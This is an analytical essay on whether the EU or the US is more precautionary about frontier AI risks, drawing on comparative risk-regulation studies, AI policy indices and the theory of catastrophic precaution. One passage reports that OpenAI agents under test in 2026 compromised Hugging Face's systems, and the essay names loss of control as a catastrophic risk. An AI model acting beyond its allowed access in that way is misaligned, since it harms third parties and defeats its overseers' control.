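# Which jurisdictions are more precautionary about frontier AI risks

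## What does it mean to be precautionary, and why is Europe assumed to be?

In risk regulation, precaution means acting against a possible harm before there is proof of it. Governments have argued for decades about how much precaution to take with beef hormones, new medicines, nuclear power and other risks. They are now having the same argument about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some developers and researchers warn that such models could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop. No catastrophe of either kind has happened, so governments have to decide what to require of developers while the evidence is incomplete. The European Union (EU) is usually expected to require more than the United States.

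American officials and executives stated that expectation openly in September 2026, when the United States hosted ministers from the G20 group of large economies at an innovation summit in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They offered their country as a model for AI policy and contrasted its lighter rules with the EU's heavier ones (Axios, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, 2026). Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, told the ministers that "new things must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", and that in the EU they are generally illegal by default (Axios, *EU tech chief*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a speech that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm" (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). That is close to the opposite of precaution,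 which concerns harms that are still hypothetical.

Some executives in Chapel Hill disagreed with Huang. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "worry is warranted", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*.

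Scholars also describe Europe as precautionary. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of European, American and Chinese frameworks, says the EU has a "precautionary regulatory philosophy". In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) traces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to a tradition of precautionary risk management, and describes American agencies as stepping in after problems have appeared. Nizza tried to show this difference with a computer comparison of the vocabulary in the AI Act and in four executive orders that President Trump issued in 2025. The Act often uses words like "high-risk", "compliance" and "conformity", while the orders often use "promote", "national" and "leadership". This is weak evidence about caution, because a product-safety statute and a presidential order on data-centre permits would use different words whatever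 their drafters thought about risk. The comparison also leaves out US state law.

The belief that Europe is more precautionary is older than the AI debate. In 1999 Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved a risk, whereas in the EU "something should not be authorized if there is a chance of risk". Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, quote him as a spokesman for what they call the conventional wisdom. They argue that this view is largely wrong because it rests on a few famous cases, such as genetically modified food.

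Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, rejected a sharp contrast between Europe and the United States on AI. "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she told Axios. She said Europe has "regulation in advance", while American rules tend to come through court cases and the states, where she counted hundreds of them (also reported in The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Virkkunen has a reason to play down the gap, since the Commission wants businesses to believe it is simplifying its rules.

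Others with less at stake have reached a similar view. Gundani-Charumbira (2026), in *How Wide is the Atlantic?*, summarises a conference at which the policy scholar Joseph Dunne and the political scientist Andreas Jungherr both disputed the slogan that Europe regulates while America innovates. Dunne argued that the two sides started from the same concerns and that some American states now legislate in ways similar to Europe. The German Marshall Fund, which published *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, took a group of American state legislators to Paris and Brussels in December 2025, where they found many EU officials who wanted to lighten the AI Act.

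### Weak and strong versions of the principle

For Wiener and Rogers, precaution is a matter of degree, and a rule is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of the harm. By this definition, one jurisdiction is more precautionary than another about a given risk if it regulates that risk earlier and more strictly. The answer may differ from one risk to another.

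The precautionary principle is a legal or policy principle that lack of certainty about a harm is no reason to delay action against it. Wiener and Rogers distinguish three versions of different strengths.

- **Uncertainty does not justify inaction.** This is the mildest version. It permits a government to regulate on incomplete evidence but does not tell it to. A legislature that accepted it could require developers to test for bioweapon risks even though no AI-aided attack has occurred, and could also decide not to.
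- **Uncertainty justifies action.** Where an activity threatens health or the environment, the government should take measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The trouble, as Wiener and Rogers point out, is that if the cause is unclear it is also unclear which measure would help.
- **Uncertainty shifts the burden of proof.** The activity stays forbidden until its proponent shows that it is safe, or safe enough. For AI this would mean no release of a frontier model until the developer had made the case for it.

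Musk's "default illegal" describes the burden-of-proof version. The Commission's 2000 statement of the principle is much milder. Wiener and Rogers read it as the weakest version plus qualifications: measures should be proportionate and take account of the costs of acting and of not acting, and research should continue after they are in force. They thought it resembled the 1993 American executive order on rule-making, which told agencies to rely on sound science and maximise net benefits.

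All three versions face the same trade-off. A government that acts early may restrict something harmless and lose its benefits, but one that waits may find that a risk it dismissed was real. Precautionary measures can also create new risks. For instance, rules that slow careful AI developers might help careless ones catch up. Wiener and Rogers therefore argue that the strongest version can defeat itself, since a regulation is also an activity that its proponents would have to prove safe before adopting.

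### Endorsing the principle and acting on it

The EU's treaties require its environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle (Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which was Article 174 when Wiener and Rogers wrote). The United States has no equivalent. Its Supreme Court ruled in 1980, in a case about benzene, that the federal workplace-safety agency must show a "significant risk" before it regulates, and American negotiators insisted on qualifying the principle in the 1992 climate treaty. Anyone who compares official commitments will therefore rank Europe as more cautious.

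Wiener and Rogers call this "confusing rhetoric with implementation", and they suggest several reasons why the two differ. American law gives citizen groups ready access to the courts, so a US negotiator who signs a strong precautionary clause can expect someone to enforce it. A European negotiator may read the same clause as more of an aspiration, and can rely on the EU's general principle of proportionality to soften it. Americans also sue more successfully after an injury, which makes advance regulation less urgent in the US. The European Commission had reasons to promote the principle that had little to do with risk, such as strengthening its authority over member states. These are hypotheses, and Wiener and Rogers say that none of them explains the whole pattern. But they are enough to show that a government may regulate much more or less cautiously than its position on the principle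 suggests.

At the Chapel Hill summit, for example, all G20 members, including the EU and China, backed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a text the United States had promoted. It commits ministers to rely on existing sector rules where appropriate, to confine new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle, and to weigh the cost of delayed adoption. The text is softer than TechRepublic's description of it as favouring rules for demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. It contains no such test and leaves each member free to make its own policy.

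The Next Web reports that the Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter tier of its online-platform law the day before the summit opened, and on the opening day sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers. The US government was urging others to take a hands-off approach while running a voluntary scheme that gave officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Altman told Axios that OpenAI's Astra model had gone through it. Comparing signatures alone would therefore miss the policy differences between Brussels, Washington and Beijing.

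### How governments regulate frontier models

A law aimed at frontier models has to define them, commonly with a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP means ten trillion trillion of them. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and so before anyone knows what the model can do. But the count is only a stand-in for ability, and better training methods can produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

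Laws on frontier AI differ in what they require of the developers they cover. Many frontier companies already publish a safety framework that sets out which severe risks they test for and how they will respond. A framework might commit a company to test whether a new model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, and to add safeguards before release if it does. Governments can leave these frameworks voluntary, or they can be stricter and require companies to publish them or penalise companies that break them. They can also call for third-party evaluation, in which an independent body tests the model or audits the developer, so that the company profiting from a release is not the only judge of its safety.

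Publication duties, tests and audits of this kind are before-the-fact control because they apply before any harm occurs, while lawsuits and penalties that follow an injury are after-the-fact control. Virkkunen's contrast between Europe and America is essentially this one. The American method can still be harsh. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 the social-media company Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for $12.19 billion over ten years, and agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The prospect of such a settlement presumably makes other companies more careful in advance, so liability does have some precautionary effect. But the restrictions on Meta came after years of use, which is late if precaution is judged by how early a government acts.

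### Catastrophic harm and consumer harm

Whether acting late matters depends on the harm. Catastrophic harm means mass death or very large damage from one event or cause. American state laws set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a far larger figure, several million deaths, as an illustration. The causes usually listed are AI-aided chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop. Chin notes that frontier companies build their capability tests around these dangers.

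The biological case is the easiest to follow step by step. A model learns enough biology to be useful in medical research. Someone who wants to kill people uses the same knowledge to develop a weapon more efficiently than they could alone, and releases it. The case is hard partly because the model has not malfunctioned. Loss of control used to sound more remote, but in 2026 OpenAI agents under test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell far short of a catastrophe, but Insurance Journal reported that it added to concern about how closely AI companies monitor their tests.

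Consumer harm is harm to individual users or other affected people, such as discrimination, deception, fraud or unsafe chatbots. The German Marshall Fund found that legislators on both sides of the Atlantic already worry about one example, teenagers whose mental health gets worse through long conversations with chatbots. These harms are serious, but they occur one case at a time, so regulators can study the early cases and adjust the rules, and courts can award damages to the people affected.

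Neither remedy works well for a catastrophe. There may be no smaller cases to learn from first, and a company that caused tens of thousands of deaths could not pay the damages. A government that waits for actual harm, as Huang advises, will eventually regulate chatbots but will act too late on engineered pandemics. Precaution therefore matters most for catastrophic risks, and a country's strictness about smaller harms is poor evidence of its strictness about these. A country could have detailed rules on biased hiring software and none on bioweapons, or the reverse.

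Some cases fall between the two. The EU regulates "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act lists harmful manipulation among these risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Which governments to compare

Seven jurisdictions, counting the American states together, have relevant policies: the EU, the American states, the US federal government, China, Britain, South Korea and Japan. The United States matters most in practice because nearly all of the largest AI companies are American, and their main competitors are Chinese. The EU matters because foreign companies have to follow its rules to sell there.

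Treating the United States as one jurisdiction would be misleading, because the federal government and the states disagree about how much caution is appropriate. There is no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states are an important source of binding rules, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. Lölfing (2026), a lawyer at Bird & Bird, describes American AI rules as a fragmented system focused largely on consumer protection. That is true of most of them, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the Illinois law is the first in the country to require independent safety audits. The federal government has pressed other countries not to create new AI regulators, and in Executive Order 14365 President Trump set out to override some state AI laws.

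The federal government also has tools that no state has, and it can use them without passing a law. The Commerce Department, for example, controls the bureau that administers export restrictions and the federal centre that works on AI standards and testing. Axios found Commerce officials competing with Kratsios' White House office for influence over AI policy, with important regulatory decisions still unsettled. So the speeches in Chapel Hill are an unreliable guide even to what the federal government will do.

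## Did Europe regulate earlier risks more cautiously than the United States?

The best-known answer comes from David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter than European ones from 1960 to about 1990, and that European rules have usually been stricter since. He and Ragnar Löfstedt called this reversal a "flip-flop" in 2001. Vogel later made the case in a book, which he summarised in *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012).

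His evidence is a series of well-known regulations. Until 1990, the United States led on pesticides, chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, car exhaust, chemical safety and the approval of new drugs. After that, the EU banned hormones in beef and milk production and antibiotics in animal feed, restricted genetically modified crops, kept hazardous materials out of electronic goods and adopted a comprehensive chemicals law known as REACH. It also did more than the United States about climate change.

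In a post for the London School of Economics, Vogel also points to treaties. The EU has ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate and agreements on hazardous-waste exports, biodiversity, biosafety and persistent organic pollutants, while the United States has ratified none of them. Vogel thinks this reflects domestic policy, since governments tend to support treaties that match their existing rules. Ratification is only a rough indicator of American policy, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority of senators can block one even if American rules already satisfy it.

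Vogel's thesis is about how often each side is the stricter one, and he describes a complete reversal only in some cases. He mainly compares the EU with the US federal government, and notes that American states, above all California, have modelled many of their rules on the EU's.

### A random sample of risks

Prominent cases may not be typical. Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef became famous because it set off a trade dispute, which many regulations never do. Wiener and Rogers had already raised this problem in their 2002 paper. To address it, Wiener, the economist James Hammitt and colleagues drew 100 risks at random for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) and compared how Europe and the United States had regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004.

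The researchers found no existing list of risks to sample from, so they made one. They searched for every study of risk perception and every risk-ranking exercise published in Europe or the United States since 1970, and pooled the 403 lists of risks they found, which held 11,992 entries. They then merged duplicates and removed entries about other parts of the world and items that no government could regulate, such as "friend does not appreciate a gift". That left 2,878 distinct risks. Most came from academic work in English, and far more of the original entries concerned the United States than Europe. The 100 risks in the sample included smog, highway safety, nuclear weapons tests, snowboarding and sake.

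For each risk, the team compiled the laws and regulations in the United States and Europe. For the United States, they used federal law, or state law where a state had acted earlier or more strictly. For Europe, they used EU law and also looked for the strictest national law, starting with Germany, Sweden, Britain, France and the Netherlands. A California law could therefore earn the United States a point even when the federal government had not acted.

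Two researchers then scored every risk for every year. They gave +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they could not tell. They averaged each risk's scores over the 35 years to get a figure between −1 and +1. Acting earlier shifts this average, but the method does not measure timing separately. If Europe restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States adopted an equally strict rule in 1990, the chemical would score +1 in each of the ten years from 1980 to 1989, and its average would be 10/35, or about 0.29.

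Old regulations were sometimes hard to find or compare, so the researchers also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3. They multiplied each year's score by this rating and rescaled the result to stay between −1 and +1, which brings scores based on little information closer to zero. If their confidence about the chemical had been 1 throughout, its weighted score would be about 0.10 instead of 0.29. They preferred the weighted scores as a more accurate reflection of their judgments.

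Across all 100 risks, the average was 0.04 with the confidence weights, very slightly towards Europe, and −0.02 without them, very slightly towards the United States. Neither differs significantly from zero. The published test statistics imply margins of error of roughly ±0.07 and ±0.1 respectively, so the results are consistent with a small difference in either direction but not with a large one.

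*The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarizes the 2011 book of the same name, edited by Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand, and gives scores for individual risks. The United States was stricter on 36 risks and Europe on 31. They tied on 21, and the researchers could not score the other 12. The United States was stricter on smoking (−0.51), carbon monoxide (−0.38) and smog (−0.33), and Europe was stricter on drinking and driving (0.83), highway safety (0.67) and timber preservatives (0.52).

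Some of the 100 entries in the random sample overlap. Four concern genetic engineering, and all four score 0.29, so one policy difference seems to have been counted four times. Roller coasters, amusement park rides, and circuses and theme parks all score −0.26. The sample therefore contains fewer than 100 separate comparisons, and the true margins of error are somewhat wider than the published statistics imply.

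### How much changed after 1990

An average over 35 years could hide a flip-flop, because an American lead in the 1970s would cancel a European lead in the 1990s. Hammitt and colleagues therefore also looked at how each risk's score moved over time. For 33 risks the two sides were equal throughout, though 12 of those are the risks for which the researchers had no information. For another 20 the same side was stricter throughout, Europe in 11 cases and the United States in nine. Twelve went back and forth. The remaining 35 moved in one direction:

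| Change between 1970 and 2004 | Number of risks | Change in score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at first, then Europe stricter | 9 | +1 | +9 |
| US stricter at first, then equal | 7 | +1 | +7 |
| US stricter at first, then Europe stricter | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| Equal at first, then US stricter | 11 | −1 | −11 |
| Europe stricter at first, then equal | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Europe stricter at first, then US stricter | 1 | −2 | −2 |

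A complete reversal counts double because the score travels the whole distance from −1 to +1 or back. The moves towards Europe add up to 26 points and the moves towards the United States to 15. Hammitt and colleagues spread the difference over all 100 risks, which gives a shift of

(26 − 15) / 100 = 0.11.

This nearly matches the change in the yearly averages. The unweighted average for the last five years of the period is 0.12 higher than for the first five, and the weighted average is 0.06 higher. Europe did become stricter relative to the United States, as Vogel says, but not by much. The unweighted average would rise by 0.12 if six risks in 100 went from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and the other 94 stayed as they were.

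Whether Europe overtook the United States in precaution depends on which scores one uses. The unweighted average was below zero until the late 1980s and rose above it in the 1990s, which matches Vogel's pattern, though the change was very small. The weighted average, which Hammitt and colleagues preferred, was above zero in every year, so by that measure Europe was already slightly more precautionary in the 1970s. The rise after 1989 is not statistically significant in the weighted scores, and it is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level in the unweighted ones. Hammitt and colleagues called the results "weakly consistent" with Vogel's thesis.

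Even this small shift could partly be an artefact of the study's methods. The team worked in the United States, where old American regulations were easier to find than old European ones, which may have made the United States of the 1970s look stricter relative to Europe than it was. The two scorers also handled missing information differently. When they knew the American rules but had found little about European rules they believed existed, one tended to record a tie and the other an American lead. Their average scores differed by about 0.1, which is as large as the shift. Both scorers still found the same slight shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990.

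### Where each side was stricter

The case studies in the 2011 book help explain why the averages are near zero. Europe and the United States were cautious about different things, sometimes within a single industry.

In the 1980s, for example, the EU banned growth hormones for beef cattle because of plausible but unproven risks, although American regulators had been approving such hormones since the 1950s. The United States took the case to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal body ruled against the EU because it had not supplied enough scientific evidence. The EU kept its ban and put up with retaliatory tariffs.

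The United States was stricter about mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease in cattle that can infect people who eat the beef. American regulators worried that infected people might pass on the human form through blood, so they turned away donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. No study had shown transmission through human blood, and the regulators called the rule a "precautionary measure". Wiener (2003) points out in *Whose Precaution After All?* that the rule carried its own risk, because turning away donors may leave hospitals with less blood for emergencies.

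With cars, Europe's caution about climate change worked against caution about air pollution. European governments promoted diesel because it reduces carbon dioxide emissions, and diesel's share of new car sales rose from 28 percent in 2000 to more than half in 2010. But diesel engines also emit fine particles that people breathe in, and strict American limits on those particles kept diesel at about 1 percent of new cars. Europe therefore looks more precautionary than the United States on climate policy but less so on air quality.

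The United States also acted first to protect the ozone layer. In 1978 it banned aerosol sprays that used CFCs, the gases suspected of destroying ozone. Oregon and New York had already banned them. The chair of the White House environmental council said that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty", which is close to the "default illegal" approach that Musk now attributes to the EU. Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community refused to. American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45 percent between 1974 and 1985, according to Fabry and Garbasso, while European consumption rose by 10 percent. The American ban was precautionary, since it came seven years before scientists found the most alarming evidence, the Antarctic ozone hole, in 1985.

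Europe led on climate change, which, like ozone depletion, is a worldwide problem caused by long-lived gases. The EU set up a market in emission permits and met its Kyoto target. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and his successor withdrew from it. Within about 20 years, the United States had gone from leading Europe on ozone to trailing it on climate.

Nuclear power may be the closest of these cases to a catastrophic technological risk, and the Wiener group's publications reach different conclusions about it. In 2003 Wiener listed it among the risks on which the United States was more cautious, partly because Americans stopped adding reactors after 1980 while France and other countries kept building. The 2011 book's chapter on nuclear power concluded that the two sides were about equally precautionary on reactor safety. Both estimated the probability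 of accidents and relied on "defence in depth", or several layers of protection in case one fails. The number of reactors is a poor measure of caution because some American plants closed simply for being too expensive to run.

In 2003, Wiener also listed the United States as more precautionary about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and Europe as more precautionary about guns and toxic chemicals. He warned that neither side's list of risks was a representative sample.

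### Does a random sample bury the risks that matter?

Vogel disagreed, replying that he had set out to describe only consumer and environmental risks that businesses cause and that are important because of their cost, political salience or the size of the possible harm. He suggested that the shift towards greater European precaution would have been larger if the researchers had weighted their 100 risks by importance.

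Adam Burgess made the same suggestion in his review of both books, *Missing the Wood for the Trees*. He thought Wiener's book had the better evidence but was still "inclined to side with Vogel's approach", because it fitted his sense of the character of European precaution. The objection about importance has some force even without that instinct, because the average gives sake the same weight as sea level rise.

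Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) answered Vogel, Burgess and other reviewers in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. They do not dispute most of Vogel's individual cases. Their book and his both find that Europe has been stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate, and that Europe and the United States converged on drug approval. But they argue that Vogel had no rule for choosing his cases, so nobody can know how typical they are. They also object to his exclusions, such as the ban on blood donors. Vogel left it out because businesses did not cause that risk, but they point out that farms, feed makers and blood banks are all businesses.

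They then applied Vogel's limits to their own sample. By a preliminary count, businesses directly or indirectly cause at least 80 of the 100 risks. All five complete reversals from American to European strictness are among those 80, which raises the share of reversals from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

This test is stricter than Vogel's thesis requires. He claims that Europe has more often become the stricter side, with complete reversals only in some cases. It is therefore fairer to compare the 21 risks on which relative precaution moved towards Europe with the 14 on which it moved towards the United States. That comparison favours Vogel by a small margin. Wiener and colleagues also played down a trend that the 2005 paper had called suggestive.

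Their answer on importance is also mixed. They argue that the 5 or 6 percent of risks trending towards Europe would have to be many times more important than all the others for Vogel to be right. But a risk that never changed sides can only dilute a trend, however important it is. The trend depends on the relative importance of the 21 risks that moved one way and the 14 that moved the other, which neither side in the dispute worked out.

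Their case is stronger on particular examples. Measured by deaths and illness, the biggest risks in either book are probably tobacco and fine particles, and the United States has been stricter than Europe about both since 1990. It may also have been stricter about terrorism. Climate change is the main exception. Tobacco is an odd example of precaution, however, because the harm from smoking was well established long before 1990. Strict rules about a proven danger show concern for health more than willingness to act under uncertainty.

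On the evidence, Vogel's argument in *The Politics of Precaution* holds for a group of prominent consumer and environmental rules, but the sample is a better guide to regulation as a whole. Neither supports Lamy's view that Europe and the United States have different general attitudes to risk.

### What the scores leave out

The tobacco example points to a limit of the scoring method. Hammitt and colleagues recorded which side regulated first and more strictly, but not when evidence of each danger emerged. A government that acted on a suspicion would score the same as one that acted 20 years after the proof, as long as each was ahead of the other side. The scores are therefore a better measure of relative strictness over time than of whether anyone acted before there was proof of harm.

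The scores also describe laws as enacted, without accounting for enforcement, so a strict rule that exists mainly on paper gets full credit. This can be misleading, as it is for fisheries. The precautionary principle guides EU environmental policy, but the EU's fisheries policy often ignored scientific advice and allowed overfishing, while the United States managed its catch with more precaution. The scores don't reflect the size of a gap either, since a slightly stricter rule earns the same +1 as a far stricter one. Hammitt and colleagues state both limits, and add that their method could not detect whether one side was more cautious about large risks and the other about small ones.

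That last limit matters a lot for catastrophic harm. Of the 100 risks, three fall in the category "war, security and terrorism" and one, sea level rise, in the category "global". Europe was more precautionary in both categories, by 0.41 and 0.52, among the largest differences in the study. But the 0.41 is an average of war and terrorism (−0.04), nuclear weapons tests (0.61) and anti-ballistic missiles (0.67), and it is not statistically significant. Governments themselves conduct weapons tests and build missile defences, so a country's restraint about them depends on its military position and is little guide to how it treats companies with dangerous products.

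The near-zero score for war and terrorism is also hard to reconcile with the case studies, which found the United States clearly more cautious about terrorism. Averaging may partly explain this, because a risk that becomes urgent late in the period has few years in which to affect its score. If the United States had been more cautious only from 2001 to 2004, and the scorers had given those judgments their lowest confidence rating above zero, the result would be about −0.04, however drastic the American measures were. The same would be true of any new technology that became dangerous near the end of the period.

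The scores stop at 2004, so they leave out some of Vogel's later evidence, including the EU's adoption of REACH in 2006 and its ban on the chemical BPA in baby bottles. In their 2013 reply, Wiener and colleagues described a project to study a representative subset of 30 risks in more detail to test explanations for the pattern. Wiener (2026) lists a 2022 comparison of environmental risk regulation in China and the United States, written with Jianhua Xu and Huanhong Li, and a forthcoming paper with Arden Rowell that applies lessons about adaptive regulation from climate change to artificial general intelligence.

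## How can caution toward catastrophic AI harm be measured?

The study of 100 randomly chosen risks could not show whether Europe or the United States was more cautious about large risks in particular. A comparison of frontier AI policies has to measure caution about those risks. Several research groups have compared national AI rules since 2025, but most combine rules on labelling synthetic images with safeguards against bioweapons in one total, so a country can score well without having any of the safeguards.

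### What existing comparisons measure

The simplest method is to count laws. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, ranks the United States first among G20 countries, with 25 AI-related laws passed between 2016 and 2025. South Korea follows with 17, Britain has six and China has one. The ranking covers only countries, so it omits the EU and its AI Act.

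These numbers are a poor measure of caution toward catastrophic harm. They would make the United States the most cautious large economy and China one of the least. The American total includes the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and has nothing to do with mass casualties. China's total is probably low because its internet regulator issues binding AI rules under older statutes, so few of them go through the legislature.

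Stanford HAI also counts federal regulations, and found 58 on AI in the United States in 2025. These include President Trump's executive order telling agencies to suspend or rescind actions they had taken under his predecessor's AI order, so removing rules raised the count. Stanford HAI warns that volume does not measure significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

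*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) looks instead at what laws contain. It compares five legal texts on 11 metrics, such as who enforces the rules, what the sanctions are and whether control comes before or after the fact. The five are the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, China's interim measures on generative AI and a Brazilian bill. The study leaves out voluntary guidelines because people who mistake them for law may think they are protected when they aren't. It finds that the EU and China rely mainly on control before the fact, and the United States mainly on lawsuits and penalties afterwards. Biden's order was a partial exception, since it made developers of the largest models test them and report to the government.

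These distinctions are useful, but none of the 11 metrics records what kind of harm a law addresses. China's measures require developers to conduct a security assessment and follow rules on content and national security before they release a generative AI service. A law that required a bioweapon test before release would get the same entry on the metric for before-the-fact control. Parts of the study are out of date, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the Canadian bill stalled. The study also does not cover American state laws, which it leaves to future research.

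In *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI laws and their enforcement in the EU, the United States, China, Britain and four other countries. They found that the main requirements usually concern transparency, accountability and fairness, and that sector-specific laws usually target hiring software, autonomous vehicles or generative AI. Enforcement cases mostly involve data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deceptive practices. Regulators have many such cases to bring, but no AI catastrophe has happened. A comparison that gives jurisdictions credit for frequent enforcement will therefore mostly measure their caution about consumer harm.

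Other researchers turn policies into scores. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. It gives equal weight to five dimensions and then applies a penalty for AI systems with unacceptable risks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* also has five categories, each worth 20 percent, and scores every item from 1, for no provision at all, to 5. Only one category concerns high-consequence risks from AI. A country with nothing in that category and full marks in the others would score

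0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 out of 5.

The framework reports each category separately because a high total can conceal a weak result for safety. It describes equal weights as a transparent starting point and does not claim that all the categories matter equally. By default, it excludes state and provincial law, so US state laws on frontier AI would not count towards the US score.

Two recent projects separate the types of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative graded more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covers 24 kinds of risk, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on the results. But the grade reflects how much text a document has on a risk, so a bill that never passed could score higher than a binding ban if the bill had several paragraphs on bioweapons and the ban had one sentence.

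The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which experts from Beijing and Cambridge led, comes closer to what is needed. It assesses the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators and names five that bear on catastrophic risk. About two-thirds of the countries have fairly stable arrangements for setting standards. On the five catastrophic-risk indicators the shares are lower:

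| Indicator | Share of 24 countries with fairly stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40 percent |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40 percent |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30 percent |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | About one-fifth |

Countries are thus weakest at limiting what a dangerous model can do once it is in use. The World Internet Conference says its assessment is not a ranking. The assessment measures capacity more than strictness, so a government with excellent testers that never stopped a release could do well on it.

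### How the weights change the answer

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on weights. Suppose there are ten AI risks. Nine are consumer risks, such as biased hiring software and fraud, and the tenth is an engineered pandemic. Country A is stricter on six of the consumer risks. Country B is stricter on the other three and on the pandemic. Each risk scores +1 if A is stricter and −1 if B is, as in the study of 100 risks. With equal weights, the average is

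(6 − 3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2,

and A is the more precautionary country. If the pandemic counts ten times as much as any other risk, the weights add up to 19 and the average is

(6 − 3 − 10) / 19 = −7/19 ≈ −0.37,

which makes B the more precautionary country. The two tie when the pandemic counts three times as much as each consumer risk. Neither government has changed a single rule.

The weight could be based on expected deaths. Suppose each consumer risk kills 100 people a year, while an engineered pandemic would kill a million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The pandemic's expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year, which justifies a weight of ten. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll falls to 100, the weight falls to one and A wins again. Nobody knows the probability for AI to within a factor of ten, so a single weighted ranking would largely reflect its compiler's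 guess. Scoring catastrophic and consumer harm separately is better because readers who have a view on the probability can combine the scores themselves.

### Why rare catastrophes are a special case

Expected deaths may still understate the case for acting early. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which many people deplete a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can overcome that problem because they see the damage, learn from it and agree on limits, but they may not get the chance to do this with a rare catastrophe.

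Wiener gives three reasons why people and governments neglect these risks. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, and here they have none. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, which he calls "mass numbing". Finally, the threat of lawsuits only weakly deters companies.

Wiener concludes that the best argument for precaution against catastrophic risks is that people can't learn from experience with them. Uncertainty alone is a weaker argument, because people can safely learn about many uncertain things by trial and error. He also finds that the public tends to worry more than experts about risks people have experienced, while experts tend to worry more about rare catastrophes. If he is right, a government that responds mainly to voters will regulate chatbots before bioweapon risks.

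AI fits this description only in part. Regulators can learn from the Hugging Face incident, so cyberattacks and loss of control may give some warning before they become catastrophic, but an engineered pandemic might not. The experts also disagree with each other, as Huang and Hassabis did in Chapel Hill.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm alone. He rejects the strongest general version of the principle for much the same reason as Wiener and Rogers, that precautions carry risks too. Under the mildest of his several versions, regulators would count the full expected harm of a catastrophe even when its probability is very low, because people tend to ignore such losses. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fire.

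The strongest form of precaution applies when nobody can put a meaningful probability on the worst outcome. Regulators then choose the policy whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Suppose the worst result of compulsory testing of AI models for bioweapon risks is a year's delay to useful products, and the worst result of no testing is an engineered pandemic. Maximin favours testing, however unlikely the pandemic is.

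Ignoring the odds is also the rule's main weakness. Someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, so regulators must judge whether one is plausible before applying the rule, and that requires rough estimates of probability. Costs matter too, because a society that spends without limit on preventing one catastrophe has less to spend on preventing others.

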